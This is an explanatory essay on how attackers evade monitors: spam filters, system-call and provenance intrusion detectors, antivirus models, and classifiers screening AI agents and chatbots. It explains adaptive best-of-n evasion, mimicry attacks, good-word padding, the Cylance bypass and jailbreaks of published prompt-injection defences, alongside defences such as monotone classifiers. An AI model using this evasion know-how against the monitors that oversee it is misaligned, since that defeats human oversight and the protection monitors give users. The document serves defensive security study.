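# Attacks Aimed at What a Monitor Counts as Benign

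## How a monitor defines benign, and what an attacker can know about it

A monitor is any system that scores inputs, outputs or internal states and flags those it classifies as harmful. Examples include spam filters, virus scanners, network intrusion detectors and the classifiers that screen requests to AI chatbots. Every monitor relies on a test that a computer can run, rather than measuring harm itself. It might count traffic as benign if it resembles last month's traffic, a message if a trained classifier labels it safe, or a picture if it matches nothing on a blocklist. An attacker can study the test and look for harmful material that passes it.

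Most monitors can be reduced to a scoring function s and a threshold t. The function assigns each input x a number, which is higher for more suspicious inputs. The monitor flags x when s(x) ≥ t and lets it through otherwise. The inputs it lets through, {x : s(x) < t}, make up its benign region.

Two rates describe how well the monitor works. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the monitor wrongly flags, and recall is the share of harmful inputs that it correctly flags. Lowering t raises both. Most of the problems described below arise because recall is measured on a particular collection of harmful inputs.

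*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives a current version of the definition for monitors of AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop and call tools. Its monitors rate the agent's suspiciousness from 1 to 10, average several ratings, and raise a flag when the average reaches the threshold. The paper also specifies which part of the record the monitor sees and how often it looks. A monitor's accuracy can depend heavily on what it judges. On prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads, meant to redirect it), monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.99, while monitors that judged the content of the conversation reached 0.52. AUC is the chance that a random harmful record gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

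### Four ways to define benign

One way to build s is to model normal behaviour and treat departures from it as suspicious. If a model fitted on ordinary data gives x the probability p(x), the score can be −log p(x), so that unlikely inputs score high. Intrusion detectors that learn a program's normal system calls work this way, as do many detectors of altered images. Axelsson calls this approach anomaly detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). It needs no examples of attacks, so it might catch new ones. But it misses harmful behaviour that looks ordinary, and an attacker may be able to gradually train a self-learning detector to treat illegitimate activity as normal.

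A designer with examples of harm can train a classifier on both harmful and harmless items. Its score is roughly an estimate of the probability that x is harmful. Spam and malware filters work this way, as do the text classifiers that screen language-model prompts and answers, the cybersecurity classifiers on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, and activation probes, which are small classifiers run on the numbers a neural network computes internally. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, point out that very little constrains the score in regions where the training set has few examples, so a low score there may be an accident of fitting.

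A blocklist scores an input x by how close it is to the nearest known bad item b, for instance s(x) = −min d(x, b), where d measures distance. An input far from every item on the list counts as benign by default. Platforms match uploads against lists of known illegal material this way, using perceptual hashes, which are short codes meant to stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses an image. In intrusion detection this approach is called signature detection, and Axelsson's criticism of it also applies here, since blocklists have difficulty with anything new and somebody has to keep updating them.

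The reverse arrangement starts from trusted items a and scores an input x by its distance from the nearest one, s(x) = min d(x, a), so inputs are suspicious by default. Some systems trust any input whose embedding is close to that of a trusted item. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or image, and similar items have embeddings that are close together. An agent design that restricts untrusted text instead of judging it is a borderline case, because it trusts text based on where it came from, regardless of what it resembles.

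A monitor with a blocklist treats everything as benign except small regions around the blocked items, while a monitor with a list of trusted items treats only small regions around those items as benign. In theory, an attacker should find it easier to leave a blocked region than to enter a trusted one, but in practice this depends on whether d tracks what people mean by "similar".

### Evasion, and what limits it

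Write h(x) = 1 if x really does harm and h(x) = 0 if it doesn't. Evasion means finding an input with

h(x) = 1 and s(x) < t.

The monitor has no access to h. If it did, its designer would use h as the score. Attackers evade the monitor by exploiting differences between the score and h.

The defender's main advantage is the condition h(x) = 1, which requires the attack to remain harmful. Without it, an attacker could get a low score simply by sending a harmless message. Biggio and colleagues express this restriction as a limit on how far the attacker can move from the original attack while seeking the lowest score. A spammer, for example, can change only so many words before the message loses its meaning. Distance is only a rough proxy for whether an attack is still harmful, though. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that for malware the size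 of the change may not matter at all, as long as the program keeps its malicious behaviour.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give the fullest account of what a real evasive object has to satisfy. They work mainly with software and list four constraints:

- The attacker can make only certain kinds of change (adding to a file may be possible where removing from it is not).
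- The object must keep the function that made it worth sending.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It must survive routine processing that has nothing to do with the monitor, such as image compression or the removal of dead code.

An attacker could not evade a monitor whose score depended only on features that an attack cannot do without. Few monitors come close to that, and with language models it is getting easier to evade safeguards while keeping the attack harmful. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the weakest model they tested lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, while the strongest lost only 7.7%.

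### A worked example

Suppose the scores of harmless inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of known attacks follow one with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of t = 2.33 then flags 1% of harmless inputs and Φ(4 − 2.33) = Φ(1.67), or about 95%, of known attacks, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Most people would call 95% recall at a 1% false-positive rate good.

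That 95% comes from a static test, an evaluation on a fixed set of attacks that someone collected before the defence existed. An adaptive attacker chooses inputs using knowledge of the defence. Let this one prepare n variants of an attack, all of them working, see the score of each, and send only the variant with the lowest. A single variant slips under the threshold with probability p = 0.0475. The chance that at least one of n does so is

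1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is about 38% for n = 10 and 91% for n = 50. The monitor has not changed, and its recall on the old collection is still 95%. But recall is an average over other people's attacks, and the attacker gets to use the minimum over their own.

Some of the example's assumptions favor the attacker and others don't. The one that favors the attacker most is that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Variants of one attack tend to share whatever gave the original away, so if one fails, the next is more likely to fail too. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful comparison, although it studied models' own refusals and not monitors. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when only its most likely answer to each was counted. If every question had the same independent 1.6% chance on every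 try, 10,000 tries per question would have produced a harmful answer to practically all of them. The actual figure was 74%, so repetition greatly raised the success rate but still failed on about a quarter of the questions.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each query its own probability of failure pᵢ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). Much of the risk then comes from the few queries with the largest pᵢ. They found that these largest values grow predictably with the number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Nobody in that setup was adapting their queries, so a small test set understates the worst case even for an attacker who only keeps trying.

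The example favours the defender by assuming that the attacker draws variants from the same distribution as the known attacks and learns nothing from one score to the next, whereas a real attacker would learn. It also assumes that all n variants still do their harm, which may be hard to arrange, and that the threshold doesn't change. The 38% and 91% figures illustrate how selection works and are not estimates for any real system.

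The gap between static and adaptive results can be larger for real defences than in the example. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards). The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The paper tested two of the defences with both kinds of attack on the same benchmark, and static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time while adaptive ones succeeded more than 95% of the time. Those two defences reword or mark up the prompt and don't score anything, so they are not strictly monitors, but static testing made them look more secure than they were, as in the example.

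Carlini and colleagues had already called tests against attackers unaware of the defence "of very limited utility". They also illustrate why random sampling can't settle a worst-case question. If a system fails one time in a billion, testing it on a million random cases has just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, whereas an adversary would search for the failure deliberately.

### Why not lower the threshold?

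Lowering t does work, at a price. The table below uses the same two distributions as before.

| Threshold t | Harmless inputs flagged | Recall on known attacks | Evasion, best of 10 | Evasion, best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.29 | 0.05% | 76% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 95% | 38% | 91% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 99% | 9% | 37% |
| 0.92 | 18% | 99.9% | 1% | 5% |

The monitor must flag 18% of harmless inputs to hold the best-of-50 attacker to a 5% success rate. On a service that handles a million harmless inputs a day, that is about 179,000 false flags.

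Even at the 1% setting, most flags are false, because harmful inputs are rare. If 100 inputs in a million are harmful, a monitor at t = 2.33 catches about 95 of them and wrongly flags about 10,000 others, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is real. Axelsson did a similar calculation for intrusion detection, using a hypothetical small site with two intrusions a day and a million log records, which he grouped into 100,000 events. With perfect recall, two-thirds of the alarms would be genuine at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% would be at 1 in 1,000. Lowering recall from 100% to 70% has little effect, reducing the two-thirds to 58%. He also concluded from research on operators in power stations and mills that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

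This is why Pramod and colleagues refuse to report F1, a common accuracy score that shifts with the share of harmful items in the test set. They fix the false-positive rate and report recall at that rate. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) similarly ask that precision (the share of flags that are correct) in fraud detection be reported only alongside an explicit base rate.

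Pramod and colleagues allow a false-positive rate of up to 10%. Commercial operators allow far less. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the production monitor on Anthropic's models, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% of production traffic. Nearly all of that traffic is presumably harmless, so the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. The top row of the table uses the same rate, and the invented monitor there catches only 76% even of the known attacks. This shows how little room an operator has to lower the threshold, but the 76% isn't an estimate of Anthropic's actual recall, because real scores needn't follow bell curves four units apart.

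Anthropic's two-stage system leaves some room for false alarms at the first stage. A lightweight probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a slower classifier, so a false alarm by the probe uses some computing time but the user never notices. The drawback is that an input can get through by scoring low at either stage. The developers still measured a lower rate of high-risk vulnerabilities for the two-stage system than for the single classifier they compared it with (0.00505 against 0.00885), and the extra computation fell from 150% to 3.5%.

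### What the attacker can see

The other reply is to hide the monitor. How much this helps depends on the attacker's remaining access, which is usually divided into three levels. With white-box access, the attacker sees the monitor's internals, including its trained parameters, and can compute s directly. With black-box access, the attacker can only send queries and see the outputs. Nasr and colleagues distinguish systems that return scores from those that return only a final output, and the attacker in the worked example needs scores. With no-box access, the attacker knows the method but can neither see nor query the deployed copy. *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) formalizes this as an attacker who knows the target's model family, has data similar to its training data, and can train a stand-in model.

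Usage varies. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls attackers "black-box" if they have little or no knowledge of the system and "gray-box" if they have more than that but less than full knowledge. Most no-box attackers would be gray-box under this scheme. NIST also counts adaptive attacks as a kind of white-box attack, which seems too narrow, since an attacker can know exactly how a defence works and still only be able to send it queries.

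Withholding scores does help the defender. In the worked example, the attacker compares scores in private and sends one input. Without scores, the same attacker would have to send variants until one passed, and would set off about 20 flags on average before the first success. An operator can act on this pattern if they count flags per account instead of treating each input separately.

The standard view in security is that a designer should not count on any of this secrecy. Kerckhoffs's principle, stated by the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, holds that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They recommend assuming that the attacker knows the defence completely, because a monitor that withstands white-box attacks also withstands black-box attacks, but not the reverse.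 They allow a defender to keep some things secret if the secret is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system.

Most monitors contain nothing that is both hard to extract and quick to replace. An operator can change a threshold in seconds, but an attacker can find roughly where it is with enough queries. Trained parameters are harder to extract but much slower to replace, and retraining on the same data is likely to produce a similar boundary, which is why it is worthwhile for a no-box attacker to build a stand-in. Carlini and colleagues accept randomness that is drawn afresh for every input as meeting both conditions, provided the defence still holds when the attacker knows the distribution.

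Kerckhoffs's principle is arguably too demanding. NIST says that white-box attacks rely on very strong assumptions and calls black-box attacks the most practical kind, and an operator who hides scores and limits queries makes evasion harder. But cryptographers can publish everything because they have security proofs that hold under stated conditions, whereas NIST notes that no information-theoretic security proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms and that developers adopt many protections because they appear to work. A monitor's reputation therefore depends on who has tried to evade it and how much they knew about it.

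## Intrusion detectors that learn a program's normal system calls

A program has to ask the operating system to open a file, start another program or send data over a network, and each such request is a system call. An intruder who takes over a mail server usually needs system calls too. Since the mail server does much the same job all day, the intruder's calls may come in an order that it never normally produces. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, built a detector on this idea and compared it to an immune system, which has to distinguish the body's own cells from foreign ones. The detector is simple enough to work through by hand, and researchers have been attacking and repairing later detectors based on it ever since.

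### How the detector learns

The detector records the calls that a program makes during normal runs and stores which calls follow which at short distances. Forrest and colleagues illustrate this with a harmless trace of eight calls:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

With a lookahead of k = 3, the detector lists everything that came one, two or three places after each call.

| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
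|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | none |

If the fourth call changes from mmap to open, four pairs in the new trace are missing from the table: open with open three places later, read with open two places later, open with open directly after it, and open with getrlimit two places later. A trace of length L contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs, which is 18 here, so the anomaly rate is 4/18, or 22%. In the notation used earlier, s(x) is the share of pairs that never occurred in training, so a trace with no new pairs scores 0.

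For the mail program sendmail, the group generated 112 messages that exercised as many normal variations as they could think of. These produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 table entries with a window of six calls, which they estimated to be 0.00005% of all possible patterns. Other programs had anomaly rates of roughly 5% to 32% when checked against sendmail's table. Successful intrusions into sendmail and the printing program lpr had lower rates, between 0.3% and 4.2%, but even a small rate stood out because further normal sendmail runs produced almost no mismatches. The group reported these rates without choosing a threshold.

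They also expected to miss some intrusions. Someone who logs in with a stolen password may do nothing unusual at the level of system calls, and some attacks exploit the timing of a program's actions without changing their order. The detector also ignored the arguments of each call, such as which file the program was opening.

### Intrusions that fit the profile

Forrest's tests measured how well the detector caught attacks that already existed. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, proposed judging a detector by its worst case instead. Let A be the set of traces that the detector accepts, and let M be the set of all traces that achieve some particular harmful goal. An attacker can evade the detector if and only if

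A ∩ M ≠ ∅.

A mimicry attack is an intrusion that falls in the overlap between A, the set of system-call sequences the detector treats as benign, and M, the set of sequences that carry out an attack. M includes variants of an attack that still work but that a static test would miss.

For this kind of detector, an analyst can compute whether A and M overlap. The detector uses only the previous five calls to decide whether to accept the next one, so a finite-state machine can represent A. Wagner and Soto described M with a second machine and used a standard algorithm to check whether the two accept any trace in common. The check took less than a second. An empty overlap rules out only the variants that the analyst thought of when describing M.

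In their own experiment, they studied pH, a successor to Forrest's detector, as it monitored a file-transfer server. pH detected an existing exploit in its original form, and they at first found no way to fit the exploit's actions into pH's profile of normal system calls. They then allowed other actions that would do similar damage, and found a trace that fully matched the profile.

Lowering the threshold can't help against an attack that scores 0, because any threshold low enough to flag it would also flag every normal trace. The problem was that pH recorded the names of the calls but not their arguments or whether they succeeded, so two sequences of calls with very different effects could produce identical records. Wagner and Soto recommended recording both, and keeping the profile of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible.

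The experiment was narrow, as they acknowledged. They tested one exploit on one server program with one detector, and they checked the trace against the stored profile but never built a working exploit from it or ran one on a protected machine. They also assumed that the attacker knows most of the profile and can take over the program without being detected. They concluded that the risk was real but couldn't say how large it was.

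An attacker can make an exploit look much more normal without knowing the detector's profile of the program. In *Evolving Buffer Overflow Attacks with Detector Feedback*, Kayacik, Heywood and Zincir-Heywood (2007) reduced an exploit's anomaly rate from about 67% to under 3% using only the rate the detector reported, which is black-box access with scores. They describe the result as effectively indistinguishable from normal behaviour. That seems too strong, because most of the intrusions that Forrest's group counted as detected had rates in the same range or below, although the programs differed and the rates aren't strictly comparable. Whether 3% is low enough to avoid detection depends on the threshold, which depends on how often the program's normal runs produce mismatches. The figure also covers only what the exploit does once the attacker has control.

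### What the attacker cannot control

Before an attacker takes control, the program is running its own code on input that its developers didn't anticipate. The attacker chooses the input but does not directly choose the system calls. Forrest's group predicted in 1996 that a program pushed into an unusual error state during a break-in would probably produce new sequences. Wagner and Soto point out that overflowing a buffer, a common way to take over a program, makes no system calls by itself. Both can be right, because the steps that lead up to the overflow may produce new sequences. In *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (2008) list anomalies from this opening stage among the reasons why mimicry may be difficult in practice. Rewriting the later part of an attack does not remove these anomalies.

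Mismatches early in an attack matter more with pH than with a detector that only raises alarms, because pH slows down suspicious programs. It delays each call by 2ᵐ time units, where m is the number of mismatches among the last 128 calls. Ten mismatches delay each call by 1,024 units, and twenty delay it by over a million. An attack could therefore stall before reaching its harmful part, even if that part would produce no mismatches.

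This suggests a general strategy of designing monitors to watch something the attacker needs but cannot shape. Most improvements to a detector reduce the overlap between A and M by shrinking A, which risks flagging more normal behaviour. Watching the opening stage leaves A unchanged and restricts M to complete attacks, including the opening, that someone could actually carry out. There may be far fewer of these than there are harmful sequences in theory.

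The profile of normal behaviour is also partly outside the attacker's control, because it depends on how people use the program. Forrest and colleagues found that only 29% of the sequences in lpr's profile at MIT also appeared in its profile at the University of New Mexico, so an attack that fits one site's profile might fail at another. But they also found that profiles of the same programs on three machines running the same operating system version differed in only 22–25% of their stored pairs, on average. That is closer to what Wagner and Soto assumed, and an attacker needs only the part of the profile that similar machines share. The 2008 paper acknowledges that nobody had thoroughly investigated how far this diversity defeats mimicry.

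Another option is to record more about the program at each call. Gao, Reiter and Song (2004), in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*, compared detectors that also read the program counter (the address of the instruction being executed) and the return addresses in memory, which show the functions that led to the call. They varied whether the detector treats calls singly or in groups that always occur together, and how many of these calls or groups it remembers. After training detectors on four to nine million calls from each of four server programs, they recommended reading return addresses, grouping the calls and remembering the two most recent groups.

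They also found that an attacker can forge the return addresses, which earlier proposals had largely disregarded. These addresses sit in the program's own memory, which the intruder controls by that point. Checking them still helps, because forging them makes the attack code substantially larger. Many vulnerabilities leave little room for injected code, so some become impossible to exploit.

### Keeping part of the test secret

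A designer can also create something that the attacker doesn't know. Wang, Parekh and Stolfo's *Anagram* applies this idea to the contents of network packets. The detector stores every short run of n bytes that occurs in normal traffic, then scores each packet by the fraction of its n-byte runs that are not stored. In one test with five-byte runs, it caught all the worms and other attacks while flagging about 0.006% of normal packets.

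An earlier detector by the same group had recorded only how often each byte value occurred, and other researchers had evaded it with a worm whose packets had normal byte frequencies. Wang and colleagues adapted that worm to try to evade the new detector, which still caught every version. The worm could not work without code that made up at least 15% to 20% of the byte runs in each packet, and the detector flagged those runs even when the rest of the packet looked normal.

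They then added a secret random pattern, different for each installation, that divides the bytes of every packet into two parts. The detector scores the parts separately and keeps the higher score. An attacker might be able to make a whole packet look normal on average, but would not know which bytes the detector will average together. Carlini and colleagues accept this kind of secret, which an operator can replace at once if it leaks. Some monitors of language models apply the same idea with secret keys.

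On average the false-positive rate stayed about the same, though it varied more from one random pattern to the next. These measurements used the detector's standard test attacks. They show how much performance the defender gives up by using a secret pattern, but not how well the secret would hold up against an attacker who knew of the scheme and tried to infer the pattern from the detector's responses.

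Wang and colleagues also consider an extreme attacker who puts almost nothing abnormal in any one packet. Catching this attacker would require a threshold just above zero, which would flag 10% to 25% of all packets. They argue that even this could be acceptable if a flag only diverts the packet to a slower, heavily instrumented copy of the server, which handles the request and checks for actual damage. If the copy takes 20% longer per request, diverting 10% of traffic would slow the average request by 2%, and diverting 25% would slow it by 5%. Anthropic's two-stage classifier likewise limits the average overhead by sending only flagged traffic to its slower second stage.

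### Do false alarms matter more?

Inoue and Somayaji (2006) argue in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* that the field was spending too much effort on mimicry. They consider false alarms and the range of attacks a detector can catch at least as important, and say designers were doing worse on both in order to resist mimicry. The argument deserves to be taken seriously, although Somayaji was defending his own designs, having worked on Forrest's detector and on pH.

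Their best evidence comes from the 1996 experiments. Of the four successful exploits in that paper, only the sendmail buffer overflow was reasonably open to mimicry. The other three abused programming mistakes and rarely used features, so the program's own code made the system calls and the attacker had little chance to disguise them. Some of the newer, mimicry-resistant detectors would have missed these three, because those detectors derived their profiles by analysing the program's code and treated every path through it as normal. This nearly eliminates false alarms, but it also accepts any attack that uses an existing path.

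They also argue that organisations had avoided anomaly detectors because of the training required and the false alarms expected, and that vulnerability to mimicry had little to do with it. Virus scanners and firewalls are also easy to evade, yet almost everyone uses them.

The figures for Anagram support Inoue and Somayaji on false alarms. Wang and colleagues equate a false-positive rate of 0.01% with about one alert an hour on one of their department's web servers. That is 168 false alerts a week, so if one new attack arrived each week, fewer than one alert in 160 would be real. Anagram was a good detector, yet Axelsson's evidence suggests that operators would stop paying attention well before false alarms became this common. Gao's group measured resistance to mimicry but assumed that their detectors had enough training data, and said that they would not consider the risk of false alarms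 further. Inoue and Somayaji complain about this kind of neglect.

The trade-off they describe isn't universal. According to the 2008 review by Forrest and colleagues, including Somayaji, a detector that added the call stack to its records improved detection and reduced false alarms. Some extra information makes normal behaviour easier to learn because it reflects how the program is built.

The count of one exploit in four is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a static test and the exploits' writers had no reason to choose vulnerabilities that would allow a disguise. An attacker who knows about the detector would prefer such vulnerabilities. The 2008 review concedes that an attacker who can corrupt a program's memory can evade virtually any system-call monitor that is the only defence. Sana Security's Primary Response, a commercial product based on the method, therefore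 put a separate layer in front of the detector to block injected code.

Inoue and Somayaji are probably right that false alarms explain why so few organisations adopted these detectors. But attackers have little reason to study a detector that few organisations use, and Wagner and Soto had warned that widespread use would make evasion routine. If false alarms fell enough for a detector to become popular, mimicry would become a more important problem.

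### Provenance graphs

Many recent detectors arrange system events into a provenance graph. Each process, file and network connection is a node, and each event between two of them is an edge. If a browser writes a file and a new process runs that file an hour later, the graph connects the two events. A detector that examines only six consecutive calls at a time would miss the connection.

Comparing entire graphs would be too slow, so the detectors break a graph into small neighbourhoods or paths, condense these into an embedding, and measure its distance from the nearest embedding learned from normal activity. They raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

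In *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023), Goyal, Han and colleagues tested five detectors of this kind, some of which they had to rebuild. They disguised more than 100 attack graphs from public datasets without changing the attacks' own actions, and every disguised graph evaded all five detectors.

The weakness was in the condensing step, where each detector discards part of the history to make comparison practical. An intruder can surround an attack with enough ordinary activity to make the condensed version look normal. The attack must still do harm, which is usually the defender's main advantage, but that requirement hardly constrains the attacker here because visiting a few more websites doesn't interfere with stealing a file.

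The attacks did not depend on exact knowledge of the detector either. Goyal and colleagues changed an important setting in three of the detectors without adapting the attacks, and the evasion rate stayed at 100% in every case but one, where it fell to 86%. Combining the three detectors did not stop the evasion. In a live trial where the attacker had no access to the victim's logs, none of the three raised an alarm, although one ranked some of the attacker's decoy activity among the most unusual on the machine.

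A general-purpose tool for fooling graph classifiers did much worse. After seven days it had not once evaded StreamSpot, one of the simpler detectors. Attacks designed around how StreamSpot condenses graphs succeeded every time, so a designer who relied on the general-purpose tool would have wrongly concluded that StreamSpot was robust.

Goyal and colleagues released their code as a benchmark, and designers have started to use it. *ProvAgent* (2026) reports stable detection on one dataset after applying the released attacks. Its detector learns what behaviour is permissible for each identity in the system, so ordinary activity from the wrong process should raise suspicion instead of lowering it. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) describes a detector that scores individual nodes by their attributes, connections and causal history, and raises an alert when at least four of seven votes agree.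 When its developers reproduced the 2023 attack, accuracy fell modestly and the malicious activity remained visible. Scoring nodes separately is a sensible defence because activity added elsewhere in the graph is less likely to hide the attack.

Both results are encouraging, but the attacks exploit the weaknesses of other detectors. For a new design they are a static test, much as the 1996 exploits were for Forrest's detector. An attacker who knew about ProvAgent's identities, for instance, would presumably look for ordinary activity that suits the process they already control. The second test also made smaller changes to the graph than those that defeated StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector in 2023.

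The survey *SoK* (October 2026) concludes that neither learned detectors nor hand-written rules were robust by construction in the settings researchers had evaluated. Small changes to commands could evade many public detection rules. R-CAID, one of the newer defences it names, ties each embedding to the root cause of the activity. This looks like another attempt to use something the attacker can't control, since an intruder can add events to the graph but has more trouble changing where a process came from.

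This depends on the graph being accurate. *SoK* distinguishes mimicry, which leaves the record of events accurate, from attacks that delete or falsify the record. If the event that links a process to its origin is missing, a detector may be unable to recover the connection. Most provenance detectors address such tampering only by excluding it from their threat models.

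## Spam and malware filters that give credit for harmless features

The provenance detectors failed because ordinary activity could hide an attack that was still in the record. Almost two decades earlier, researchers had found the same weakness in spam filters, where simple arithmetic can explain it.

### How a filter adds up evidence

A naive Bayes filter learns how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate email, then scores a message x by adding up the evidence from its words:

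s(x) = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each later term is a word's weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate email. The filter is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently within each kind of email. Logistic regression, also known as maximum entropy, adds up weights in the same way but chooses them to separate the two classes as well as possible. Many later monitors, including learned filters for language-model prompts, combine evidence in more complicated ways.

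Suppose spam and legitimate email are equally common, so the first term is zero, and ignore the small contributions from absent words. With invented frequencies and logarithms to base 2, the weights might look like this:

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate email containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 8% | 0.5% | +4 |
| claim | 8% | 1% | +3 |
| offer | 8% | 2% | +2 |
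| attached | 1% | 4% | −2 |
| Thursday | 0.5% | 4% | −3 |
| minutes | 1% | 4% | −2 |

Suppose the threshold is 3, which corresponds to odds of 8 to 1 that a message is spam. A message with the first three words scores 9, or odds of 512 to 1, and the filter blocks it. If the sender adds the other three words, the score falls to 2 and the message gets through. The fraudulent offer works as well as before.

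Giving credit for ordinary words is reasonable as long as senders don't choose their words with the filter in mind. A real email about a prize probably contains words like "attachment" and "Thursday". But the filter's word frequencies come from past emails, and a spammer can easily add words that look legitimate.

### Good words

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words a spammer would have to add. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in early May 2004. They set the false-positive rate high, at 10%, partly because users mislabel some of their mail. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

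| What the spammer can do | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess without any feedback | 112 words | 149 words |
| Send about 3,000 to 4,000 test messages | 59 words | 20 words |
| Send about 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 words | 9 words |

Withholding the filter's scores did not prevent the attack, because the attacker only needed to know whether the filter blocked each test message. It did mean that the attack took many more queries. Lowd and Meek point out that tens of thousands of queries might be worthwhile for someone sending ten million emails but not for someone targeting a thousand accounts.

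The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it was easier to evade once the spammer could send queries. It relied more heavily on individual features. Its most negative weight supplied 63% of the credit needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. The spammer had to add 60% to 100% more words to evade a version trained to keep its weights smaller.

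Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam because spammers had already been padding their messages with them, and the filters had learned to associate those words with spam. Lowd and Meek found only one effective remedy, frequent retraining, which also works by teaching the filter to associate the added words with spam. The query-based attacks reduced the amount of spam blocked by 63% to almost 100%, but after retraining on disguised messages, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attacks.

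The disguised messages in the second test used the same word lists as those in the retraining data, but a spammer could look for new words after each update. Lowd and Meek only "assume (and hope!)" that retraining would keep ahead of such a search.

### The Cylance antivirus case

In July 2019 CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product from BlackBerry's subsidiary Cylance, turned out to have a similar problem. It used a neural network to score programs from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most benign). Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, found that the product greatly raised a file's score if the file contained material resembling one particular piece of trusted software.

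According to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution by masking malware*, Cylance's antivirus product missed almost 90% of the 384 malicious programs that Skylight altered, and all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019. One well-known hacking tool's score rose from −852 to +999, one point below the maximum, so no usable threshold could have caught it. SC Media attributes the bias to Cylance's whitelisting of certain programs, perhaps to avoid flagging them by mistake.

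The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes notices about software flaws, cited a reported success rate of about 85% and a rate of 50% in Cylance's own tests (*Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass*, 2019). It considered the attack easy at either rate. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the flaw but denied that it was a "universal bypass", saying that it affected one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. That is a fair point about the whole product, since other components might still stop the malware. But a component that fails on half of the altered files in Cylance's own tests offers little protection against anyone who knows about the flaw.

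Cylance released a fix within three days. It added checks for tampering to the part of the product that reads files, changed the model to detect when some features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop the published attack but thought the remaining features would "almost certainly" allow other attacks. The center inferred this from attacks on other neural networks and did not test the repaired product.

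### Filters in which nothing lowers the score

A more thorough fix is to stop giving credit for harmless features. Write x ≤ x′ if every feature of x′ is at least as large as the same feature of x. A classifier is monotone if

x ≤ x′ implies s(x) ≤ s(x′).

Suppose the monitor flags x, so that s(x) ≥ t, and the attacker adds content that turns x into x′. If additions can only increase the features, then s(x′) ≥ s(x) ≥ t, and the monitor flags x′ too. This holds however much the attacker adds and however well they know the classifier, so the defense satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle without needing a secret.

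A linear filter is monotone if none of its weights is negative, because adding features to a message then can't make s(x′) − s(x) = Σ wᵢ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ) negative. With the three negative weights in the example set to zero, the spam message scores 9 with or without its padding.

The monotone filter can also block legitimate email that the original filter would let through. Suppose a colleague's email contains "prize" and "offer" along with the three office words. The original filter scores it 6 − 7 = −1 and lets it through, but the monotone filter scores it 6 and blocks it. Raising the threshold to 7 would let the email through, along with any spam that scores below 7. In practice a designer would retrain the filter instead of just deleting weights, but the retrained filter still could not use ordinary words as evidence that an email is legitimate.

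*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to neural networks. If every layer has non-negative weights and an activation function that never decreases, raising an input can never lower a layer's output, so it can never lower the final score. Harmless examples still matter in training because they help set how much suspicious evidence triggers a flag.

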